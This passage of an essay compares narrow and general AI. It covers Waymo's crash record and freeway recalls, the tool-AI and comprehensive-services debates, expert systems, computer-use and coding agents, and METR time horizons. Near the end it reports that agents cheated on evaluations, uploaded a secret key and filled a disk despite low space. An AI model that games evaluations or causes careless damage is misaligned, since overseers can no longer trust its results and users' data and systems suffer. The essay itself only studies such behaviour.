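| Main results | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes; 82% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Main weakness | The company's own method, and few serious crashes | Researchers' judgement about which crashes to count |

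The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for dangerous districts may also explain part of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, but the sample was small. Both analyses depend on mileage data from Waymo, so the IIHS study is only partly independent.

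Better perception probably does not explain the whole reduction. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated in 2020 that sharper perception and freedom from drowsiness or drink would prevent only about a third of crashes. Cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to avoid the rest. A reduction of two thirds suggests that Waymo's cars also drive more cautiously than people. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

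Waymo's safety record is some of the best evidence that a machine built for one job can outperform people at it in a place not modified for the machine. The record applies to surface streets in the cities Waymo chose.

### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a request to a person at a remote centre. The request might include the car's camera views and a question about whether a lane is closed. The person answers or suggests a path, but the car's software still controls the steering and braking and can reject the suggestion.

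In remote driving, a person would steer and brake over a video link. At 30 mph a car travels nearly 7 metres in half a second, so even a short delay could cause a crash, and a lost connection would leave the car with no driver. Remote driving also requires one person for each moving car. A remote assistant can help many cars in turn, because each car needs an answer only occasionally and can usually wait for it. A wrong answer can still cause a car to make a mistake. California's 2026 rules set new standards for remote staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

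Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. They drove 33.3 million miles in that time, an average of 206 miles per stop. The comparable estimate for Boss in the 2007 race was about 18 miles, on a much easier course.

If requests for help are independent, a car has a 98% chance of completing an average passenger trip of 4.25 miles without help. Its chance of completing a 200-mile day without help is only 37%. A Waymo is therefore highly autonomous on any one trip, but the service cannot run without people. Reimer objects to the term "autonomous driving" for this reason and prefers "highly automated".

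The rate of help requests did not improve from the previous quarter. The software may still have been improving, since Waymo was also putting cars on more difficult roads and cautious cars request help more often. The rate also omits mistakes that the software fails to detect, which are an important kind of failure, because a car requests help only when its software registers a problem.

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

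In November 2025 Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California. Freeways have no junctions or pedestrians, but they have roadworks, where a fast-moving car can kill a worker.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

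Waymo took its cars off freeways again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owns the cars, such a recall usually means a software update. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone anyway. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and gradually resumed freeway trips with passengers from late July.

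After the fix, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November three Waymos entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, police cars were holding back traffic by driving slowly across the lanes, and a Waymo tried to overtake them, partly on the shoulder.

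On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars in its fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but moved off too early. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem with an update.

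The freeway recall still had no permanent fix on 30 November, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for lifting the ban. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel and runs its taxis on surface streets.

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they do not contradict Waymo's crash figures. The benchmark for those figures also excludes freeways. People drive into roadworks too, and without a human rate for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often. The DMV was still reasonable to act before anyone was hurt, because Waymo had already tried and failed to fix the problem.

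The incidents also came in clusters. Seven cars made the same mistake in one day because they all ran the same software. A weakness in one human driver does not appear in thousands of others at the same moment. A weakness shared by a whole fleet, like the MCAS flaw in every 737 MAX, can do a lot of harm before it shows up in the average crash rate.

Waymo used the same remedy after its cars had trouble with flooded roads. Its interim response, according to NHTSA, was to add weather restrictions and update its maps. Shrinking the operating domain works quickly and needs no new ability, which is an advantage of narrow systems, but it also takes away part of the service.

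### How narrow a robotaxi is

A Waymo car is narrow in its use because it only drives from place to place. Its operating domain is also limited, though far larger than a metro line's. A Waymo filing shows that the California DMV approves that domain, down to the type of vehicle.

The capability of Waymo's car is harder to classify, but the car is best described as a narrow system whose developers depend on general models to build and test it. The models in the car turn sensor readings into trajectories, and a passenger cannot get them to write an essay or a computer program. Distillation for driving probably removes most abilities unrelated to driving, but Waymo has not described what remains of the vision-language component in the car. If general models were banned, the existing cars would still run, but Waymo would lose some of the tools it uses to improve them.

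Waymo opened its driverless services in Phoenix and San Francisco before Google released Gemini in December 2023. The IIHS data end in 2024, so much of the safety record probably comes from cars that relied little or not at all on general models. This is strong evidence that narrow engineering could produce a safe paid taxi service in a few cities, given more than a decade of work and a very rich owner.

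It is less clear whether narrow engineering alone could have taken the service to 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo was adding general models while it expanded, and its descriptions of the system don't include a measure of how much those models helped. The general models have not solved the problem of rare cases. Waymo says its Gemini-trained component is crucial in situations such as a police officer giving hand signals, yet in November 2026 it had to recall its whole fleet because cars failed to stay stopped for those signals.

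## The early case for narrow AI as a safety strategy, 2012 to 2019

While engineers were working on self-driving cars, AI safety researchers were debating whether very capable AI would have to be general, and whether it would have to act on its own. Most of this debate took place before anyone had built a large general model, so it relied on analogies with ordinary software and guesses about how AI would develop.

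### Tool AI

The Singularity Institute, a charity, worked on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. It expected such a system to have a utility function, a formula that scores possible states of the world, and to try to maximise that score. The institute therefore wanted to find a utility function that would be safe to maximise.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director Karnofsky (2012) explained why, and put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the AI's design beforehand.

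Karnofsky's alternative was AI that works like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can follow, adjust or ignore. It has no reason to mislead anyone, because its instructions end with displaying the result. Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent in two steps:

1. Both calculate which action *A* would give the highest value of some quantity *P*, based on a data set *D*.
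2. The agent carries out *A*. The tool shows *A* to the user, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options.

If the first step is separate code, as Karnofsky believed it was in nearly all modern software, programmers can choose either version of the second step. A "tool-AGI" could then be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

Some people had told Karnofsky that a powerful AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. If it needed more data, it could identify what to collect, and people could decide whether to collect it. Developers might still build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but Karnofsky thought anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe utility functions. He recommended security measures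 to stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that a tool would need much of the same safety work as an agent. A planner can't check every possible action for a hard problem, so its recommendation depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. The user may also be unable to check the recommendation. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can tell unaided whether a proposed DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer.

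Requiring the program to give convincing explanations creates another problem, because it would choose words for their effect on the listener. In an example from the debate, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain, which drives the patient to suicide. The program scores well because its prediction was accurate and its solution was free.

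Yudkowsky also denied that most software only makes suggestions. Computers allocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without human approval. The history of narrow automation supports him. Google's data-centre cooling system began as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but its developers later let it apply the settings itself because staff found doing so by hand laborious. Gwern Branwen made a general argument that such pressures turn tools into agents.

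Karnofsky was closer to right on whether general ability requires action. The first widely used chatbots could discuss many subjects but ordinarily only gave answers, which is roughly what he meant by a tool-AGI. Yudkowsky's warning about answers that people cannot check also applies to these chatbots.

### AI that does not act and AI that is not general

A narrow system can take actions, and a general system can be limited to giving advice, but writers often treated "tool", "narrow" and "non-agentic" as near-synonyms.

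| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Route planner | Chatbot |
| Acts | Autopilot, robotaxi, Knight Capital's order system | Coding agent |

Karnofsky's proposal belongs in the top right of the table, and most of the machines that have run for long periods without people belong in the bottom left. The success of these machines is therefore weak evidence for tool AI, and the success of chatbots is weak evidence for narrow AI.

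The two restrictions also protect people in different ways. If a system only gives advice, a person with the time and knowledge to recognise a bad recommendation can reject it. Limiting a system to a narrow job protects people even without supervision, but it doesn't prevent failures within that job, such as the MCAS crashes.

### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute argued that AI could come to do everything people do without anyone building a single general agent. He called this model comprehensive AI services. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

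Drexler's main example is translation. The system takes in text, produces text in another language and stops. Translating a chemistry book well may require a lot of knowledge about chemistry, but the system uses that knowledge only to translate. Drexler's 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. Other services would be agents. A self-driving car has to plan and act, but its task is still bounded.

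The services in Drexler's proposal perform narrow tasks, but some have broad knowledge. His proposal is therefore less strict than a ban on broad capability, and closer to limiting systems to narrow uses.

The services become comprehensive because some of them create new services. Drexler reasons that AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing networks, choosing training settings and testing the results. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these too. By 2017 researchers had already used machine learning to design neural networks and find better training algorithms.

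Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One AI service would discuss the request with staff, another would propose designs, and others would train the system and look for faults. The hospital would receive a program that could schedule operations but not redesign itself. The developers would receive records of its use and could later release a better version. In this way, AI could speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself.

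The services also need a way to find each other. Drexler suggests representing each request and each service as a long list of numbers, or vector, and comparing their directions:

similarity = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| × |*k*|)

Here *q* is the vector for the request and *k* is the vector for the service. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated. A request to translate a German contract into English would land near a legal translation service. If no service is nearby, the development services have to build one.

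### Why Drexler saw no need for a general agent

People want particular things from AI, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and Drexler argues that no single service requires every skill. Human organisations already divide work by skill. A chemical company, for example, employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who can train separately because their subjects overlap so little.

Even a system trained for one task may divide that task among its parts. One translation model from 2017 contained thousands of small networks, and a routing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the small networks came to specialise in different aspects of language, though nobody had assigned them these roles.

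Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything. In the 2018 talk he asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis, and why anyone would think of these as one task. He also expected a self-improving agent to be harder to build than a set of services, because the agent would have to contain all the machinery of AI research.

### What made services safer

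The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that, for a wide range of long-term goals, an agent would benefit from protecting itself and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that this doesn't apply to a system whose only goal is to translate the sentence in front of it. Long-term plans would waste such a system's resources, so training for speed and efficiency should tend to remove them.

Separate services also give people more places to intervene. Developers can limit the information each one receives and retains, test a fixed version before releasing it, and have independent services criticise each other's proposals. Drexler expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, which usually leave enough time to compare options.

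Like the safety layer in a chemical plant, the critics help only if they are independent. A critic that misses the same problems as the service it checks adds little protection.

Learning from many copies should also reduce errors. Drexler calculates that if developers correct each new error as soon as one of *N* copies encounters it, any particular copy has at most a 1/*N* chance of being the one affected. Waymo's closed-lane incidents continued after a fix, which shows how hard that condition is to meet.

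Drexler did not claim that services would be safe by default. They could help people build dangerous general agents, and a group of interacting services might start to behave like a general agent. A system with unrestricted internet access, trained to increase the money in certain accounts, might bet against a share price and then crash a power grid.

### Whether general agents would do better

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

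Ngo used writing his own essay as an example. It required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression drew on wide background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could form this impression and pass it to another that writes essays. A computer might learn its own way to divide the work, but people might then be unable to say what each part does. Ngo also noted that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so building those faculties into one system could be more efficient than repeating them in every service.

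Shah made a similar prediction based on the history of machine learning. Systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems with hand-designed structure in vision and language, and this seemed to be happening in robotics too. He expected services to arrive first because structured approaches need less computing power, but he thought a general agent would outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

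Drexler's report treats training a whole system together as a good way to build one service, but that does not imply that one system should provide every service. Waymo's merged models, for example, still only drive. The main disagreement was over whether merging would still help when the jobs were unrelated, and nobody could settle that in 2019.

Coordination was another difficulty. A service that assigns work to all the others needs broad knowledge and must follow long-term plans, so it could come to resemble the general agent it was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well such work can be divided.

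Competition might also lead companies to replace human decision-makers. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, and it might then give its combined services an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler hoped that people would use AI services to build strong defences before a dangerous general agent appeared. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop someone from assembling such an agent from the available services as soon as they could. Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone.

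Dai also pointed out that a bounded planning service, which stops when its plan is finished, can still produce a terrible plan. Asked how to cure cancer, it might propose steps that would cause human extinction. Shah thought that faults in a plan would be easier to find and fix than faults in an agent's goals. But somebody still has to check the plan, so this protection has the same weakness as tool AI.

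### Misuse and easily measured goals

The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Book Review* (2019) how little space Drexler's report gives to misuse. A service that works perfectly can still help criminals or hostile armies, or make a social network more addictive. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said he worried more about whether organisations shared society's goals than about whether they could align their AI.

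People can misuse both narrow systems and general models, though general models can serve a wider range of harmful purposes. Misuse still limits what narrow design can achieve, because restricting a system to one job is no protection if the job is harmful.

Alexander also describes a concern of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI may be better at pursuing easily measured targets, such as clicks or profits, than vaguer ones, such as giving people something of real value. AI could therefore strengthen some of society's worst tendencies even if no AI system had aims of its own.

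Ngo later questioned whether narrow, non-agentic systems could do lasting harm in this way. He argued that such systems would also help people solve problems, and that a firm that chases a crude measure such as revenue growth may go bankrupt while a more far-sighted rival survives. Christiano replied that his claim had not been about narrow systems. He feared systems that would understand the world in detail and adapt their actions to achieve their goals, possibly over long periods.

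Christiano argued that even if Facebook's news feed increases political polarisation, it does not choose posts for that long-term effect, any more than a toaster plans to fill the world with toast. He and Ngo still disagreed about how easily AI trained on short tasks would come to pursue long-term goals. But the exchange weakens the case that narrow systems without such goals could take control of the future from people, though it does not rule out the ordinary harms of clickbait and crude targets.

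### The predictions after language models

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and concluded that its abstract model fitted events quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

| Prediction in 2019 | Drexler's assessment in 2023 | How well it has held up |
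|---|---|---|
| AI will automate AI research piece by piece, without self-modifying agents | Correct so far; language models help train other language models | Well, though general models do much of the work |
| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | One general technology can translate, write code and answer medical questions | Poorly |
| A system can have broad knowledge and still keep to its task | Correct, with flaws | Partly; users can sometimes get round the restrictions |
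| AI will be able to predict what people approve of | This has happened | Well, though predicting approval does not guarantee good behaviour |
| A single general system will be more complex to build than services | Language models weaken the argument significantly but not decisively | Poorly for work with text and code |
| General agents will offer little extra value | Services reduce their value, but people will probably build them anyway | Doubtful, since general models now work as agents |

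Drexler was most clearly wrong about single systems. In his 2019 report, he called generality "a challenge, not a default" and found it difficult to imagine what it could even mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. Language models showed much of what it could mean. They are trained on the single task of predicting the next piece of text, but doing this well across a huge collection of writing requires some knowledge of both organic chemistry and ancient Greek. The same training would do little to teach a robot to play tennis, because text contains little of what it needs to control its arm.

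Drexler also thought it implausible that reinforcement learning on one system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text rather than through reinforcement learning, so they are not strictly a test of this claim. But Waymo's use of Gemini, which can also hold a conversation, suggests that the two tasks share more useful knowledge than he expected.

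The prediction about agents is harder to judge. Drexler was mainly doubtful about agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. A coding agent that completes an assigned task and stops would count as a service in his model, even if it can do thousands of other tasks. The model is hard to refute because almost any useful AI provides some kind of service. Its claims about how developers would build those services are easier to test, and have proved less accurate.

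### Many services on one model

Some current systems fit Drexler's model closely. Waymo, for example, uses separate models for driving, simulating traffic and finding mistakes. Many products based on language models also combine several models with ordinary software and give each part a particular role.

One broadly trained model often underlies many different services, and this is where Drexler's account fits least well. He regards the shared model as helpful because developers can easily adapt it to a focused role. It helps narrow-by-design safety much less, because a service built this way is narrow only in its use. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models can also play an AI bent on world conquest if prompted to.

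Sharing a model also makes it harder for services to check each other. If a proposer and a critic are copies of one model with different instructions, they are likely to share some blind spots. Developers can train the copies further to make them differ more, but the benefit depends on how much their errors differ, which has to be measured for each pair.

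## Tasks that stayed manual until general models arrived

Drexler imagined developers building a separate service for each job. Engineers had been trying to do this for office work, programming and housework since the 1970s, with much less success than with trains and refineries. Progress sped up sharply once they could start from broadly trained models.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules, which engineers write after interviewing specialists. One of the best known is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules and worked backwards from possible conclusions. To decide whether a particular bacterium was to blame, it found the rules that could establish this and prompted the doctor for the facts they required.

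Each rule had a number showing how strongly it supported its conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them like this:

combined strength = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

Two rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gave 0.8.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the MYCIN program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for a medical student.

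Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by only 52 favourable ratings to 50, but it clearly performed at about the level of an expert. However, it relied on a person to examine each patient, order tests and write up the relevant findings first. Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

The computer scientist John McCarthy showed in 1984 how little knowledge MYCIN contained beyond its rules. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of dehydration first, because MYCIN had no information about the need to treat the diarrhoea too. Its rules recorded specialists' conclusions without most of the knowledge behind them, so it could not detect when a case fell outside its domain.

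XCON was more successful commercially. It checked orders for VAX computers, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built to each customer's requirements, and worked out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. According to a university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

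XCON's rules described DEC's parts, so engineers had to keep changing them as DEC introduced new ones. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed each year. A new rule could affect when older ones applied, which made changes increasingly hard to check, and DEC had to pay for expensive rewriting. A thermostat doesn't need this upkeep when the furniture in a room changes, because its formula doesn't describe the furniture.

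### Office work on a computer

In the 2010s, banks and insurers began using robotic process automation, software that repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. A typical script opens a form, copies the policy number into an old database and saves the record. It can do this thousands of times a night if the form keeps its layout and the policy number is in its box rather than in an attachment.

The consultancy EY reported in 2016 that 30–50% of first projects to automate office work with scripted software robots failed. In a Deloitte survey from about the same time, only 3% of organisations had scaled up to 50 or more robots. Many office procedures have too many exceptions to script, and the scripts need repairs when the software they operate changes.

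A computer-use agent takes instructions in ordinary language. It sends a screenshot to a general model, which chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing a word. Software carries out the action and takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats. Because the model works from screenshots, nobody has to describe a form in advance.

OSWorld, a test of short desktop tasks, came out in April 2024. At that time, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5% of a corrected version, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that developers have reported above-human scores for several models.

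Those tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 longer workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading a guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an old claim. A new email changes the task partway through. Some of the evidence also conflicts, so the agent should ask the user about the conflict before submitting the claim.

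Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the workflows and earning 54.8% of the available partial credit. Each attempt cost about $72, or about $350 per completed workflow. Stronger models have come out since this test in June 2026.

If a 1.6-hour workflow were 48 two-minute tasks in a row, each with an independent 83.5% chance of success, an agent would complete only about one workflow in 6,000. Agents do much better, so their failures are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* supports this. The agents had little trouble with clicking or writing code, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

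A script is still the better choice for a form that never changes, because it is cheap to run and does the same thing every time. Agents are more useful for the irregular work around the form, which people used to do because nobody could script it.

### Programming

Programmers have automated parts of their own work for decades. Yacc, a tool from 1975, uses a description of a text's grammar to generate the code that reads it. Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, introduced in 2013, writes small programs from examples. If a user types "J. Smith" next to "John Smith", it can shorten every other name in the column. It searches programs in a small language designed for editing text, so it cannot write any other kind. DeepCoder, a research system from 2016, used a neural network to guide a similar search, but its programs were at most about five lines long.

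OpenAI's Codex (2021) was a language model trained further on public code. Given short English descriptions, it solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, a larger model trained on general text, solved none. OpenAI found that starting from a GPT model sped up Codex's training but did not improve its final score. Early progress therefore came more from a huge and varied collection of code than from knowledge of unrelated subjects. Broader knowledge probably became more useful once agents started working from bug reports, which might concern anything from tax rules to chemistry.

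A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the program and uses any error messages to try again. These messages are a big advantage, because the agent can often learn from them that it has failed and where. An office worker who sends an invoice to the wrong department may get no such warning.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time that people typically need for tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

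chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

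Some doublings of AI's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on some measures but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The same month, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

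### Handling objects in unfamiliar homes

Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked unattended in homes since 2002, largely because they can bump into furniture without doing harm and never have to grasp anything. Handling objects is much harder. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley folded 50 out of 50 towels it had not seen before, but took about 25 minutes per towel.

The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015 tested robots designed to respond to disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a small vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Teams had practised nearly all the tasks beforehand, and human operators guided the robots over a deliberately unreliable connection. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The fastest robot, from the South Korean university KAIST,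 took almost 45 minutes, and many others fell over.

Google built RT-2 (2023) by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots, so that it could produce arm movements in much the same way as words. In situations missing from the robot recordings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data. Training on web data let RT-2 identify the object in a request but did not teach it new ways of moving.

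In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. The model chooses the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", then generates movements for about a second at a time. It had learned from robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. It could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes, though it still chose wrong steps and fumbled objects.

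In November 2025 the company described achieving longer runs by having a broadly trained model practise one job at a time, with people correcting its mistakes. One version made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Broad training helped these robots cope with new objects and places, but they needed practice at a single job before people could leave them alone for long.

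Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, divides the work between two models. One plans and can look up information online, such as local recycling rules, and the other controls the robot's movements. Robots still cannot do many household chores. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

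### What these tasks have in common

Office work, programming and housework share three features that help explain why narrow systems struggled with them. People state the goal in ordinary language, and the goal changes with each request. Nobody can list all the inputs in advance. And when something unexpected goes wrong, the machine usually has to find another way to finish, because stopping leaves the job undone.

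Driving is a useful test of this explanation because it has only some of these features.

| Task | Goal | Inputs | Response to an unexpected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless train | Fixed | Mostly known in advance | Brake and wait for the control room |
| Robotaxi | An address, with the same rules on every trip | Impossible to list | Stop safely or ask remote staff |
| Office work | Different for each request | Impossible to list | Find another way or ask the user |
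| Programming | Different for each request | Impossible to list | Read the error and try again |
| Housework | Different for each request | Impossible to list | Find another way without breaking anything |

A narrow system can work even when its inputs are unpredictable. City streets constantly produce unfamiliar scenes, but Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver more than three years before Google released Gemini. Nobody can list every sentence a translator might face, but specialised neural networks were translating well by 2016. In both cases the goal stays the same, so developers can collect millions of examples of one task and score every attempt the same way.

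Recovery from errors doesn't separate the two groups well either. Waymo's cars still stop for human help, and *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents built on general models were poor at fixing their own mistakes. Poor recovery better explains why people still have to supervise these agents than why narrow systems failed.

The changing goal separates the groups best. A robotaxi company can spend more than a decade on one job because it will sell the same job millions of times. An office has thousands of small jobs, few of them common enough to justify a separate engineering project. Aguirre may be right that developers could train a narrow system for nearly any well-defined task, but somebody would first have to define each task and collect examples of it. With a general model, the user can often define the task in a sentence.

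This explanation is uncertain because general models arrived along with far more computing power and data. With the same resources, narrow systems might have gone further than XCON or Flash Fill did, as the Codex result suggests for programming.

### How reliable agents are unattended

Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a 12-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that software can score.

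OpenAI has published figures on real work by its own researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

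Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two points, but Naam (2026), a critic of horizon forecasts, reached a similar 80% estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours when he extrapolates from benchmarks. Some delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

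In September OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set priorities and judge results. The announcement is compatible with the October figures, since an agent can complete some very long tasks while failing many shorter ones. Performance also varies a lot by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

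The newest models have the same problem outside the companies that make them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

An unattended agent may also cheat or cause damage, which can be worse than failing. METR (2026) detected more attempts at cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder, the model's time horizon was either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent inadvertently uploaded a secret key with a project. Another filled a computer's disk with audio files despite having detected that space was low.

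People use these agents anyway because many of their failures, such as bad code, can be discarded, unlike a bad aircraft landing. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, and on average each researcher's agents ran for a combined 46 hours a day. People still have to choose the tasks and check the results, so although broad ability has made these agents very useful, they are less autonomous than a driverless metro train.

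### A general model and a narrow driver on Mars

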